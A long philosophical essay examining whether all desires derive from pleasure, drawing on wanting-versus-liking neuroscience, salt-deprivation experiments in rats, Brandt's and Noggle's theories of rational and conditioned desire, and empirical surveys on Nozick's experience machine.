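Researchers can measure liking by watching an animal's face. Rats lick their lips at pleasant tastes and gape at nasty ones. These expressions change in the same circumstances as people's reports of pleasure. Hunger, for example, makes food taste better to people and makes rats show more liking for sweet tastes. The inference from a lip-lick to a feeling of pleasure depends on this match. Researchers measure wanting by how hard an animal will work for a reward and how well it resists distraction on the way.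 People can rate how much they want a thing and how much they like it.

Wanting and liking usually rise and fall together, but drugs and diseases can separate them. Chocolate milk tastes just as good to patients with Parkinson's disease, although they have lost many of the brain cells that produce dopamine. Drugs that block dopamine make people want cocaine and amphetamine less, but people still enjoy taking them. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels work harder for sweet food and are less easily distracted, but they show no extra sign of enjoying it. In people, dopamine increases caused by a drug correlate with how much they say they want more of it, but not with how much they say they like it. Garson notes that liking seems to depend on other brain chemistry, including opioid receptors.

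Even if these processes are separate, people easily confuse them, perhaps partly because the processes share brain cells. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* cites recordings in which a single neuron carried signals of liking, wanting and learning at different moments.

None of this yet refutes premise 1. The mice were working for sweet food, which they enjoyed, so they could have come to want it through pleasure in the usual way before the extra dopamine strengthened the desire. On Berridge's theory, addiction works similarly. Repeated use of a drug sensitises the dopamine system to it, so the user still wants it long after the pleasure has diminished. Someone who started taking a drug because it felt wonderful has a desire that began with pleasure, even if the drug makes him miserable ten years later.

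Garson is also cautious about how far wanting and liking separate in people. Some Parkinson's patients seem to want more and more of their medication, L-DOPA, without greatly enjoying it, and may recognise this. That is a problem for the view that people ultimately want only pleasure, but these patients may still enjoy the drug a little. Berridge told Garson that the literature seemed to contain no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something while believing that getting it would bring no pleasure at all. Garson thinks researchers would need such a case to refute inferential hedonism decisively.

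Premise 1 can be false even without a case of someone desiring something they don't expect to enjoy. An exception only has to be a desire that did not start from pleasure. For example, a woman might confidently expect to enjoy holding her newborn baby, and enjoy it when she does, although no earlier pleasure taught her to want it.

### Rats that wanted salt

Salt comes close to the better test. Rats and people normally dislike a salt solution stronger than seawater, and rats gape when they taste it. But when their bodies are short of salt, they enjoy it. The rats lick their lips, and people report that it tastes good. So an experimenter can give a rat only unpleasant experiences of strong salt, then make it short of salt so that it would enjoy some.

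*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes a 2009 study of rats that had never been short of salt, so they had never found an intense dose pleasant. Yet the first time they were given one while short of salt, their brains showed the activity that goes with wanting.

Brain activity is indirect evidence, since it shows wanting only if researchers have identified the right signal. Robinson and Berridge (2013), whom Garson cites, tested behaviour instead. They used rats that had learned to avoid a cue paired with unpleasantly strong salt. When the rats became short of salt, the cue attracted them, even before they had tasted the salt as pleasant.

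The simple learning rule gets this case wrong. Suppose three nasty tastes, each with a reward of −1, have lowered the cue's value to −0.657. When the rat first becomes short of salt, the rule leaves the value there, so the cue should still repel it. One pleasant taste, with a reward of 1, would raise the value only to −0.160, and a second would raise it to 0.188. But the real rats were drawn to the cue without any pleasant tastes. A more elaborate rule could let the state of the body change the value directly, but then the rat's need for salt, not its past pleasures, would be making the cue attractive.

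Any discomfort from being short of salt may explain why the rat is restless, but it doesn't explain why the rat goes towards the salt, even if a defender of premise 1 might say that the rat seeks salt as a means to relief. The rat had never been short of salt before, so it had no way of learning that salt would relieve it, and all its experience of strong salt was bad. The attraction therefore has neither an instrumental nor an associative origin of the kind that premise 1 requires.

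The result also partly supports Butler. Rats find strong salt about as attractive as a stone until they need salt, and then they find it delicious. But the hungry rats liked sweetness more, which suggests that, with some tastes, appetite increases a pleasure that would be there anyway.

A rat's attraction to a cue might be more like a reflex than a desire. The relevant desires, like Clara's for Tom's welfare, involve some idea of what one wants and can combine with beliefs about how to get it.

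Anthony Dickinson's experiment with sugar water and nausea makes this worry more serious. His rat kept its goal until it tasted the sugar water again, whereas in the salt experiment the change in the body alone was enough to change behavior. Dickinson's two systems could reconcile these results. The salt cue may have acted on the system of reflexes, which responds directly to the body's needs. The search for sugar water came from the system of goals and beliefs, in which the rat had to learn from experience that its goal was no longer good.

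Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine think this is what feelings are for. In a passage Garson quotes, they describe conscious pleasure and displeasure as an interface between the two systems. The body reacts to poison, or to a shortage of food or water, and the animal feels the reaction. The feeling changes the value the animal places on the goal, and the new value controls what the animal does next. If every goal got its value this way, animals would learn their desires in the full sense from pleasure and pain, and premise 1 would have better evidence than anything in Gay or Mill.

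The nausea experiment shows only that an unpleasant feeling can remove a goal the rat already had. As Garson presents the theory, creatures typically have ultimate desires for such things as food and water, which pleasure strengthens and pain abolishes. On this account, pleasure and pain mainly change existing desires rather than create new ones.

The salt experiments show an attraction that did not come from pleasure, at least in rats, but it may be too simple to count as a desire. The nausea experiment involves something more like a desire, but it shows only that feelings can change the desire, not where it came from. A defender of premise 1 could concede that the attraction to salt, and perhaps thirst and the urge to cling, did not come from pleasure, and still maintain that all desires involving more thought did.

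### Could parents learn to care?

Parents make plans and sacrifices out of concern for their children, so this concern is more than a reflex. If Sober and Wilson's evolutionary argument is right, it is probably an ultimate desire. Garson points out that selection might have given parents both this desire and an ultimate desire for their own pleasure. That would still count as altruism, since one of their ultimate desires would be for the child's welfare.

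Stephen Stich doubted that a hedonistic parent would be less dependable. He also objected that natural selection does not always produce the best design, and Garson agrees.

Using the argument against premise 1 raises a further difficulty. Sober and Wilson compare two parents, neither of whom *learns* to want the child to do well. But natural selection could have made babies delightful to their parents, who would then come to care about them by association. After some weeks of delight, such a parent would care about the child for its own sake, and her concern would no longer depend on any belief about future enjoyment. It would be an ultimate desire, as Sober and Wilson conclude, but she would still have learned it through pleasure.

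A parent who had to learn to care from her feelings might be less dependable than one who cares from the start. Newborns need the most help when they are also causing sleepless nights, so she might learn the wrong lesson. That is a reason to expect some concern to be in place before the rewards arrive. The argument also depends on the assumption that both designs use the same amount of energy, since they use the same mental machinery.

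Garson notes that this assumption fails when the machinery differs. He says this to defend his own theory of what sustains desires, since nobody knows whether a brain needs more resources to strengthen desires through pleasure than to strengthen them in some other way. The same problem applies to how parents acquire their concern for their children. Being born with a desire (or with a disposition to develop it on becoming a parent) probably requires different machinery from learning it through pleasure, and nobody has shown that the two need the same resources. The evolutionary argument is therefore good evidence that parents want their children to do well for the children's sake, but weaker evidence that they did not learn to want this from pleasure.

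### Not learned from pleasure, or not accompanied by it

A desire is an exception to premise 1 if pleasure did not teach it, whether or not pleasure accompanies it. People who argue about the premise often appeal instead to whether a desire feels good to satisfy. Defenders point out that parents enjoy their children and scientists enjoy discoveries. Critics point to addicts who get little pleasure from their drugs, or to soldiers who die for a cause.

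Whether a desire came from past pleasure is a separate question from whether satisfying it brings pleasure now. The addict may have learned to want the drug because it once felt wonderful, and he goes on wanting it now that he hardly enjoys it. His desire still fits premise 1, and an origin filter would remove it. The salt-hungry rat will enjoy salt as soon as it tastes some, but it was drawn to the salt before it had ever enjoyed any, so an origin filter would not remove the attraction.

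The same distinction limits what defenders can infer from the pleasure parents take in their children. A mother would delight in seeing her baby thrive whether she was already disposed to care about it or learned to care because it gave her pleasure. To tell these histories apart, we would need to know what she wanted before the baby gave her any pleasure, and an adult's memory of her own first motives is poor evidence of that. Nobody has run anything like the salt experiment for most human desires. Premise 1 therefore remains unproved for most of the desires it is supposed to cover, and it probably fails for some of the simplest.

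## Do acquired desires fade once their origin is understood?

Even if premise 1 is true of most desires, with a few possible exceptions such as thirst, premise 2 still needs a reason for giving up the desires that grew out of pleasure. Perhaps no reason would be needed if people lost these desires once they understood their origin. But that is only a prediction about what people would stop wanting. It doesn't show that they *ought* to stop, since understanding a desire's origin might remove a harmless desire but not a ruinous one.

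### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt's version of the information filter counts a desire as rational if it would survive criticism by facts and logic, and irrational otherwise. To test a desire, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt called this procedure *cognitive psychotherapy* in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Sennett points out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the name is misleading, because it does not refer to any particular treatment that therapists use.

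According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the facts include everything the person could learn from the scientific theories and methods of her time, and she has to take them in while alert and without doubting them. Sennett reports that Brandt also ruled out helping the process along with prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments or relaxation exercises, because any of these could bring in somebody's values.

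Brandt applied the test to intrinsic desires, which facts do not obviously weaken. A woman who likes turning taps for its own sake will still like it after learning that the water is off. Brandt answered that people acquire such desires by conditioning and can lose them by undoing the conditioning. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes three ways to do so. A person can pair the thing she wants with something unpleasant. She can stop pairing it with anything pleasant until the attraction fades. Or she can remind herself how it differs from things that resemble it. Piper considers this third method the most important for Brandt's argument, and it is also the easiest to carry out just by thinking.

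Brandt expected the procedure to expose four kinds of mistaken desire, and Piper illustrates each. The first kind rests on false beliefs. For example, a man wants to become a stockbroker because he thinks his parents want him to be financially secure for life, then learns that they care more about whether he is happy. His desire seems instrumental, so the example is a poor test of how facts affect intrinsic desires. The second kind comes from advertising or the surrounding culture instead of experience, such as a distaste for a low-prestige job that would be satisfying in practice. The third generalises from an untypical case, as when someone avoids all dogs because one bit him. The fourth is a lasting drive for something that was severely lacking in childhood, which can lead a poor child to become an adult who cannot stop accumulating money.

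### A craving for condensed milk

Piper also imagines someone who, as an infant, associated condensed milk with being looked after. As an adult he craves it so strongly that he neglects friendship and other sources of emotional support.

Suppose he tries Brandt's procedure at forty. He works out that his mother's attention, which used to come with the milk, was what comforted him, and that a tin from the cupboard brings none. He also reminds himself that a friend might give him attention. He has to picture all this clearly and repeatedly when the craving comes. If the craving shrinks, Brandt counts it as irrational to that extent, though the man may still like condensed milk in his coffee.

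The simple learning rule applied earlier to the miser suggests why Brandt insisted on repetition. Under that rule, a cue loses value only when an expected reward fails to arrive, so knowing a fact would not by itself weaken a desire. Vividly picturing the fact would have to work like a disappointing experience. If each session counts as a trial without a reward, a craving that starts at 0.657 takes eight sessions to drop below 0.05. But by the same rule, pleasant thoughts would sustain a desire. A woman who pictures her friend accurately and in detail will probably enjoy it, so the procedure might well strengthen her affection.

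Understanding his childhood helps the man find his mistake, but the mistake is expecting milk to provide the care he wants. If he had learned to value friendship in the same way, he would have nothing to correct, because friends often do comfort people.

### What Brandt thought would survive

In 1979, Brandt worried that his procedure might weaken almost every learned desire, and he seems not to have expected it to leave only a desire for pleasure. Any learned desire differs in some details from the experiences that produced it, so enough reminders of those differences could conceivably weaken it. In a passage that Piper quotes, his examples include a liking for Christmas carols, affection for one's mother and even the desire for one's own happiness. If every desire that could conceivably weaken counted as irrational, so would "virtually all learned likes and desires", and Brandt rejected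 that standard for this reason. He counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection *would* diminish it.

Piper replies that this is not a distinction, because what would happen under therapy is still merely conceivable, not actual. That seems hasty, since we can conceive of a steel pan shattering when dropped, even though it would not. Similarly, there can be a fact about whether a man's affection for his mother would survive reflection, although it may be hard to discover without making him reflect.

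Brandt also accepted that some desires would resist any amount of reflection because people had learned them so firmly at an early age. He wrote that, by his definition, "these qualify as rational". On this account, many desires for things other than pleasure should survive reflection.

Ten years later, in "Fairness to Happiness" (1989), he appears to have defended a narrower conclusion. Silverstein reads the paper as claiming that something is good for a person only if she would desire it when "fully and vividly informed", and that only happiness meets this condition. Silverstein treats the 1979 book as a fuller presentation of the same theory, so Silverstein evidently did not see the paper as a reversal.

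The two positions may be compatible if Brandt was asking a different question in each work. The 1979 book is about which desires are rational, while the 1989 paper is about what is good *for* a person. A woman could rationally want her mother to flourish without her mother's flourishing being part of her own good. Brandt described his later view as a "carefully restricted form of desire theory", and the restriction may have excluded desires of this kind. If he meant that informed people would desire only happiness, he was making a much bolder prediction, and his own remarks about firmly learned desires count against it. The argument from origins depends on this bolder claim, because the argument is about which desires remain, not just which ones bear on a person's own good.

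### Facts that remove the wrong desires

The prediction would support premise 2 only if fading were a sign that something was wrong with a desire. A man who enjoys kissing his wife might well stop wanting to if he repeatedly pictured the bacteria in a human mouth, in accurate detail and at the appropriate time. He makes no mistake in wanting to kiss her, yet Brandt would have to call his desire irrational. Brandt cannot easily dismiss the bacteria as irrelevant because, as Piper notes, he defines relevant information as information that affects the desire.

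The same definition is too permissive about other desires. Piper imagines someone whose desire to drink herself into oblivion is unaffected by what she reads about livers and life expectancy. Under the definition, those facts are then irrelevant and her desire is rational. Sennett similarly describes an alcoholic who loses his family, job and friends and still cannot stop drinking. He objects that Brandt considers only how a person's desires respond to the facts, not whether they respond as they should. He suggests that desires unaffected by facts might be neither rational nor irrational, in which case surviving the procedure would not count in a desire's favor.

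Whether a desire survives the facts can also depend on how they are presented. Clara would stop wanting cake if she took a long look at her dental X-rays. A table of average decay rates might leave her desire unchanged, and a beautifully lit film of someone icing a sponge might strengthen it. All three could be accurate. Telling her to use the most vivid presentation does not settle the matter, since the X-rays and the film are both vivid. If she used both, the result would depend on how long she spent on each. Sennett notes that a person can properly appreciate a fact when forming a belief without repeating it or picturing it vividly. If repetition or vividness changes Clara's desire, the change may be due less to the truth of the information than to the way she took it in.

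He also questions what the change would prove. Drugs, psychoanalysis and conditioning can alter desires too. Few people would infer from the effects of a drug that desires are chemical errors, so the effects of information need not show that facts can refute desires. Brandt would need to explain why information has a special authority. Brandt could reasonably reply that people want to act on the truth, but then they would trust the procedure because of that wish, and they might not extend that trust to images chosen to disgust them.

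Learning where a desire came from can also make it stronger. Piper asks whether someone's wish for a wealthy lifestyle would disappear when he thought about his early poverty. He might congratulate himself on how far he had come and want the money more. Or the desire might be so deep in his character that reflection could not change it. This objection is especially damaging to the prediction that understanding a desire makes it fade, because the man knows exactly why he wants money and is proud of it.

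### The sailor who became a banker

The psychologist Gordon Allport thought that motives generally outlast their sources. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) describes a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living. Now a rich banker, he still longs for the sea, and the longing grows as his need for the income recedes. Allport also describes a craftsman who cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money and nobody praises it. In another example, a mother who at first looked after her child only out of fear of the neighbours comes to love him, and still loves him after he has become a criminal and the neighbours are telling her to stop.

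Allport used the term *functional autonomy* for the way adult purposes stop depending on the drives they grew from. He allowed that every adult purpose can be traced back to infancy, probably to bodily tensions, so he accepted something fairly close to premise 1. But he thought the tie breaks as a person matures, and that whatever remains of it is "historical, not functional".

If Allport was right, telling someone where a desire came from should have little effect on it. He thought the stubbornness of neuroses confirmed this. He cites the writer W. E. Leonard, who traced an intense phobia back to a locomotive that had frightened him as a small child. Leonard could explain his fear as a child, but not why he was still afraid.

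Allport's other evidence is mixed. In one experiment, a researcher twice applied collodion, a sticky solution, to rats' ears, which made the rats scratch and clean themselves. A month after the experiment began, no irritation was visible under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning themselves far more than untreated rats. This shows that behaviour can continue after its cause has gone, but a scratching habit is not much like a love of the sea. Allport also cites studies in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than finished ones and went back to the interrupted tasks despite opposition. These tendencies are closer to desires, though they lasted for much less than a lifetime.

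The psychologist William McDougall had objected to an earlier version of the idea. He asked why, if habits can become motives, perfected skills such as getting dressed don't acquire more and more driving force. Allport replied that only unfinished skills and interests drive people. A child learning to walk wants to walk for its own sake, but later walks to get somewhere. Art, science and love are never complete, so they continue to move people. This might explain why the miser's love of money grows when simple conditioning predicts that it should fade, since he can always add to his fortune. But Allport offers no direct test of this, and the miser's enjoyment of thinking about his fortune would also explain his persistence.

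Functional autonomy is compatible with Garson's view that pleasure maintains ultimate desires, because the banker presumably enjoys the sea when he gets there. But he would not discover this present enjoyment by investigating his past, as he would the wages he once needed.

None of this shows that the banker *should* keep his longing. Allport's examples of autonomous motives include phobias and compulsions as well as craftsmanship and a mother's love, so a motive can become independent of its origin without being worth having.

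### When is a conditioned desire someone's own?

A defender of premise 2 might say that conditioned desires are not really the person's own, whether or not they would fade. Noggle (1995), in *Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire*, considers when this is true. In his example, a psychologist kidnaps Jack and conditions him to feel a strong urge to bark like a dog whenever he sees a necktie. Jill also wants to bark at people in neckties, but in her culture mourners wear neckties and barking is the polite way to greet them. Only Jack's desire seems alien to the person who has it. Most people would also deny that barking is good for Jack, except as a way of relieving the urge.

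Whether a desire is a person's own does not depend only on whether conditioning produced it. Noggle describes a man called Hansel who wishes he were less easily distracted at work and deliberately conditions himself to want to work. His new desire seems to be his own. Consent alone does not make a desire one's own either. If a psychologist first conditions a woman called Gretel to want more conditioning, her agreement to the next session does not make the resulting desires hers.

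Noggle's explanation uses what he calls a *quasi-belief*, a state that helps produce desires as a belief would, but that reasoning did not form and cannot remove, and that the person cannot detect by introspection. He once cut himself opening a box. A week later he reached for a knife and suddenly drew back, although he still believed that using one was quite safe. He concludes that something in him represented the knife as very dangerous and, combined with his desire not to be hurt, made him draw back. Similarly, self-defence students keep retreating from attacks long after they are convinced that stepping aside is safer.

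On this account, a desire is alien when it comes from a quasi-belief that contradicts what the person believes. If Jack was shocked whenever he failed to bark, he has the quasi-belief that barking prevents pain. He knows that it no longer does, so his desire to bark is alien. Whether Hansel's desire to work hard is alien depends on what his reward does for him. If a colleague rewards his work with a cookie that is his only food all day, he will acquire the quasi-belief that work relieves hunger, and his desire to work will be alien if he later believes that it doesn't. If he is well fed and the cookie makes him feel proud, he will acquire the quasi-belief that work raises his self-esteem. He agrees with that, so the desire is his own. Noggle thinks psychologists could tell the two cases apart by checking whether Hansel works harder when he is hungry.

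Ordinary upbringing can produce either kind of desire. A girl whose parents smile when she thanks people may grow up wanting to thank people, with the quasi-belief that thanks please others. She also believes this, so the desire is her own, although nobody asked for her consent. Her brother, whom their parents scolded for leaving food on his plate, may still feel compelled at fifty to finish every meal. If he knows that nobody will be angry when he leaves food, his compulsion is alien in Noggle's sense, even though his parents meant well.

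The man at sixty who cannot stop wanting money may be in the brother's position. His desire may come from a quasi-belief that more money will get him things he wants, though he no longer believes this. Noggle would say that satisfying a desire that rests on a false quasi-belief does not in itself make a person's life better, at least on theories that tie a person's good to her informed desires. This gives premise 2 some support, but only for the man's love of money. Clara's concern for Tom grew out of pleasant evenings with him. If a quasi-belief lies behind it, it is presumably that Tom's company is enjoyable, which is true and which she believes.

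Noggle's theory also makes conditioned desires less independent of other desires than Allport thought. A quasi-belief has to combine with some other desire, so Hansel's urge to work would still depend on his hunger or his wish for self-esteem. Noggle notes that rats trained with food run a maze more when they are hungry. Allport cites rats that had learned a habit when hungry and often still performed it when full. Both findings can be right, since a habit might depend on hunger at first and gradually stop depending on it. Noggle also mentions experiments in which rats with much more training kept going after food that experimenters had tainted.

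The same question applies to Clara's concern for Tom. If it rose whenever she was short of fun and disappeared whenever she was content, it would look like a disguised means to pleasure, and she might have reason to think less of it. If it stayed steady, it would be independent of the pleasure that produced it, and the pleasant evenings would only help explain how it began.

A defender of premise 2 could still object to how conditioning works. Noggle finds alien desires repugnant because they guide people with information that has bypassed their reason. All conditioning can bypass reason, so perhaps people should discard every desire it produces. Noggle does not go that far, since he accepts Hansel's desire when it agrees with what Hansel believes. A baby's desire to be comfortable has never passed through its reason either, so a filter this strict could also remove the hedonic desires that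 are supposed to remain.

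## Does refusing the experience machine refute the claim?

If people's acquired desires were just by-products of pursuing pleasure, people might be willing to give them up for enough of it. The American philosopher Robert Nozick thought most would refuse, and he devised the experience machine thought experiment to illustrate this. Many philosophers have since treated it as the decisive objection to hedonism.

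### Nozick's offer

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she was actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick asked whether she should plug in for life, choosing her experiences in advance.

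Nozick excluded several easy reasons for refusing. A person would not need a good imagination, because she could choose from a library of experiences that companies had drawn from research into many other people's lives. Every two years she would come out for ten minutes or ten hours to select the next two years. In the tank she would not know that she was there. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside, and Nozick told readers to ignore who would service the machines. He also did not accept a few moments of distress beforehand as a reason to give up a lifetime of bliss.

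When Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989), he dropped the breaks and asked about using it for the rest of a person's life. Friendly beings from another galaxy now supplied the machines, and users could programme in some uncertainty. He also made the question more exact. Nobody doubts that life in the machine would be better than a life of torture, so he asked whether it would be the best life there is, or tie for best, as it should if only inner feelings count.

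Nozick gave three reasons for refusing. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor kind, only "an indeterminate blob". And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could construct. He then imagined further machines to supply what the first one lacked. A transformation machine would make a person brave or kind before she plugged in, and a result machine would produce whatever effects she would have had on the world. He found these disturbing too, because they would live people's lives for them.

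The argument against hedonism is that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, so more than feeling is good for them. This infers a claim about value from a claim about what people want. A hedonist who argues from the origins of desires must justify the same kind of inference, but for the opposite conclusion.

### From caring about something to being better off with it

Silverstein thinks this gap is easy to miss because "matters" has two senses. If it matters to a man whether it rains today, he has hopes that depend on the weather. If he says that philosophy is all that matters in life, he probably means that a good life consists of philosophy. Nozick's readers agree that things other than experience matter in the first sense, and then appear to have agreed that those things also matter in the second.

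In 1989, Nozick denied that the machine is defective simply because it fails to give people what they desire. He wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important. On this view, a refusal is evidence that people have noticed something of value. This inference holds only if what people want is a good guide to what is good for them.

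Silverstein considers how well desire could serve as a guide to what is good. Getting what one wants cannot simply be one's good, since people often get what they wanted and end up no better off, and Nozick's allies mostly reject that theory themselves. Even the desires that nearly everyone shares may not point to what is good, since nearly everyone wants to be rich and some people live well without money. A critic of hedonism could answer that most people want money only for what it buys, and could appeal instead to widely shared intrinsic desires.

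Silverstein uses an imagined case to argue that widely shared intrinsic desires don't settle what is good for people. Tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes them enormously addictive, and before long most of the world wants to smoke only for its own sake. The smokers don't enjoy it, and they are unhappy because they neglect everything else. When the American Cancer Society offers them a cure, they refuse because all they want is another cigarette. If their shared desire settled what is good for them, smoking would be the only good thing in that world.

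The example shows that such desires can be wrong, but fallible evidence can still be good evidence. The smokers' craving also differs from most people's wish to live in the real world, because a chemical produced it, it makes them miserable, and it crowds out everything else they used to care about.

The smoking world is also a problem for the argument from origins. An origin filter would keep the craving, which did not grow out of pleasure, but it would remove any friendships that had grown out of happy evenings before the cigarettes arrived. A smoker who followed premise 2 would therefore give up what remained of his friendships and go on smoking.

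There is a simpler reason why refusing the machine might be weak evidence of what is good for someone. *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Well-being* (Kawall, 1999) describes a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. Most people would say he sacrificed his own well-being. If getting what he valued had made him better off, his act would have been prudent, not a sacrifice. People who turn down the machine may likewise be giving up some of their own good for something they care about more.

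Kawall also doubts that refusals have much to do with machines. Suppose someone could have an extremely happy and productive life in the real world, and make other people happier too, but only by leaving home and never seeing family or friends again. He thinks most people would also refuse this. If so, they are refusing to abandon their commitments, and contact with reality may have little to do with their refusal.

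Nozick tried to exclude moral reasons for refusing the machine by letting everyone plug in. Silverstein replies that a life in a tank might still strike people as ugly, or as a waste of human abilities, without being bad for the person living it. James Griffin insisted that he preferred reality because it would make his life better *for him*. This is one person's report of his own reasons, and Silverstein doubts that anyone can separate what is good for them from other kinds of value so cleanly. That doubt weakens the evidence against hedonism but does not show that Griffin was mistaken.

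### An attachment learned from unpleasant surprises

Silverstein's main reply explains why people would refuse the machine even if happiness were the only thing good for them. He argues that happiness conditions people's desires and, citing Sidgwick's paradox, that people who aim too single-mindedly at pleasure tend to miss it. Together, these effects lead people to want friendship and independence more than happiness itself.

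Sidgwick gives the example of an artist, who gets intense pleasure from creating, but apparently only while he is absorbed in the work and forgets about the pleasure. Mill had similarly written in his *Autobiography* that people are happy only if their minds are fixed on something other than their own happiness.

Silverstein explains the attachment to reality in the same way. People repeatedly find that deception ends in suffering, so they come to want contact with reality, at first because losing it hurts and later for its own sake.

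People learn to want things other than happiness, such as contact with reality, because in ordinary life deception usually hurts them and aiming directly at happiness usually fails. Neither is true in Nozick's machine, but people still have the desires they formed outside it, so they recoil from it. Silverstein thinks this is a sign that their intuitions are working properly, since wanting to stay in touch with reality serves them well in ordinary life. He still thinks they would be better off in the machine.

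A hedonist who accepts this story should expect people to refuse the machine, so their refusals need not embarrass him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* objects that the story depends on psychological hedonism, to which the refusals are themselves a counterexample. That misses Silverstein's point that happiness has led people to want other things more than happiness. The article's better objection is that nobody has measured how far pleasure-seeking explains the refusals. It suggests that pleasure-seeking plays a modest role. Just as people put off going to the dentist although it would spare them pain later, they may turn down the machine partly because the thought of the tank is unpleasant now.

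The story's use of Sidgwick is a weak point. Sidgwick said that the impulse towards pleasure fails if it is *too* predominant, while Silverstein says that happiness "invariably" eludes anyone who pursues it exclusively. But people often pursue a particular pleasure directly and get it, as when someone runs a hot bath. Conditioning on these occasions should strengthen many direct desires for pleasure. It would weaken a lifelong policy of seeking nothing else, but few people have ever tried that. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, treats the paradox as a contingent practical problem, which seems about right. The paradox helps explain why people care about their friends, but it is less clear why it should make them turn down a pleasure that they believe is certain to arrive.

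The account is also hard to test against what people choose. If most people had accepted the machine, Silverstein could have said that their desire for happiness, which conditioning also strengthens, had outweighed their other desires.

### How much has to come from happiness?

Silverstein's stronger conclusion is that hedonism best explains why all desires, even the desire to stay out of the machine, can be traced to happiness. But he also says happiness need only be a large part of the explanation.

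This argument needs more than the claim that a large part of our desires come from happiness. If nine desires in ten came from happiness, there would be no universal pattern for hedonism to explain, and the tenth might be the desire not to live in a delusion. Even the more modest claim that refusals are weak evidence requires that the attachment to reality in particular come from happiness, and a general truth about most desires would not establish that. Silverstein points out that deception usually hurts. That would teach people to dislike it, but they might have disliked it anyway. Cicero's Stoic speaker thought that children enjoy working things out even when they gain nothing by it. If he was right, some concern for how things are may be present from the start.

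Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, argues that the psychological story would not support hedonism even if it were true. He compares it with an evolutionary one. If people have their values because those values helped their ancestors to reproduce, it would not follow that "reproducing is good" is more reliable than other value judgements, still less that nothing else is good. Lin allows that Silverstein may have been addressing only people who already argue from what we desire to what is good for us. Such people might have to consider the history of those desires, but that would be a problem for their method, not a reason to believe hedonism.

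Silverstein's explanation also leaves open whether people who recoil from the machine are making a mistake. Suppose a boy stops hitting his sister because his parents scold him each time. At thirty he still doesn't hit people, even when it wouldn't get him into trouble. Few people would call his restraint a mistake, because the scolding taught him something worth learning.

A person may have learned to care about truth because being deceived often hurt her. If happiness is all that is good for her, this concern is useful in ordinary life but deprives her of a great deal of happiness when it leads her to refuse the experience machine. If knowing what her life is really like is also good for her, then painful deceptions taught her to value something worth valuing, and she is right to value it even when the deception would be pleasant. Her history of learning fits both views, so anyone who says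 her concern misfires is already assuming that its purpose is to make her happy.

Silverstein could get some help from Noggle's idea of a quasi-belief, the hidden state that makes a conditioned desire alien when it contradicts what the person believes. Suppose a man is convinced the machine would never hurt him, but recoils because something in him still represents deception as painful. His reluctance would be like Noggle's when he drew back from a knife he thought was safe. But another man might give the same answer to Nozick's question without any such error, because he wants his children to love him and knows the machine would supply only the appearance of their love.

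### What people say they would choose

For decades, philosophers assumed that nearly everyone would refuse the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested this by surveying four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each survey presented one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who answered Nozick's scenario, 66 chose reality.

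Many of those who refused the machine gave weak reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of them had ignored one of the stipulations, for instance by worrying that the machine might not work. Another 9 per cent gave reasons such as how depressing it would be to come out every two years. Guido Löhr found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality failed to imagine the scenario as stipulated, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

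Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the offer in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had lived their lives so far inside a machine. In the wording that *a response to experience machine* (2022) quotes, the people in charge apologise for connecting the wrong person and offer a choice between going back to "your real life" and staying, with the memory of the conversation removed. Some students read that their real life was in a maximum security prison, and others that they were really millionaires in Monaco. In another version, real life was simply nothing like the life they had known.

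De Brigard attributed the results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are. But people start in reality in Nozick's scenario and in the machine in De Brigard's, so the bias now favours the machine. Weijers tried to design a scenario in which it favoured neither. His students had to advise a stranger called Boris, who has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and will not remember choosing. The students had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family, friends and society.

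Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared a short version of Nozick's machine with an "experience pill", which changes how a person feels without putting her in a tank. The table gives the share of people who chose to use each one.

| Choice | Who answered | Chose machine or pill |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | 79 first-year students | 16% |
| Stay in the machine, or go to a real prison | 24 American undergraduates | 87% |
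| Stay, or be a real millionaire in Monaco | American undergraduates | 50% |
| Stay, or lead an unfamiliar real life | American undergraduates | 59% |
| Boris's choice, with more pleasure in the machine | 77 first-year students | 55% |
| Enter a machine (short version) | Hindriks and Douven's participants | 29% |
| Take an experience pill | Hindriks and Douven's participants | 53% |

(Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gives 82 as the number of people who advised Boris. Weijers's own notes have 77, which fits his percentage better.)

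The often-quoted contrast between 16 and 87 per cent exaggerates the effect of the status quo. The 87 per cent were avoiding prison, and Nozick had said that his question was not about dire alternatives. De Brigard also never gave his students Nozick's scenario, so the comparison is between different groups in different places. Weijers warns that one cannot tell how much of the gap comes from differences between the groups.

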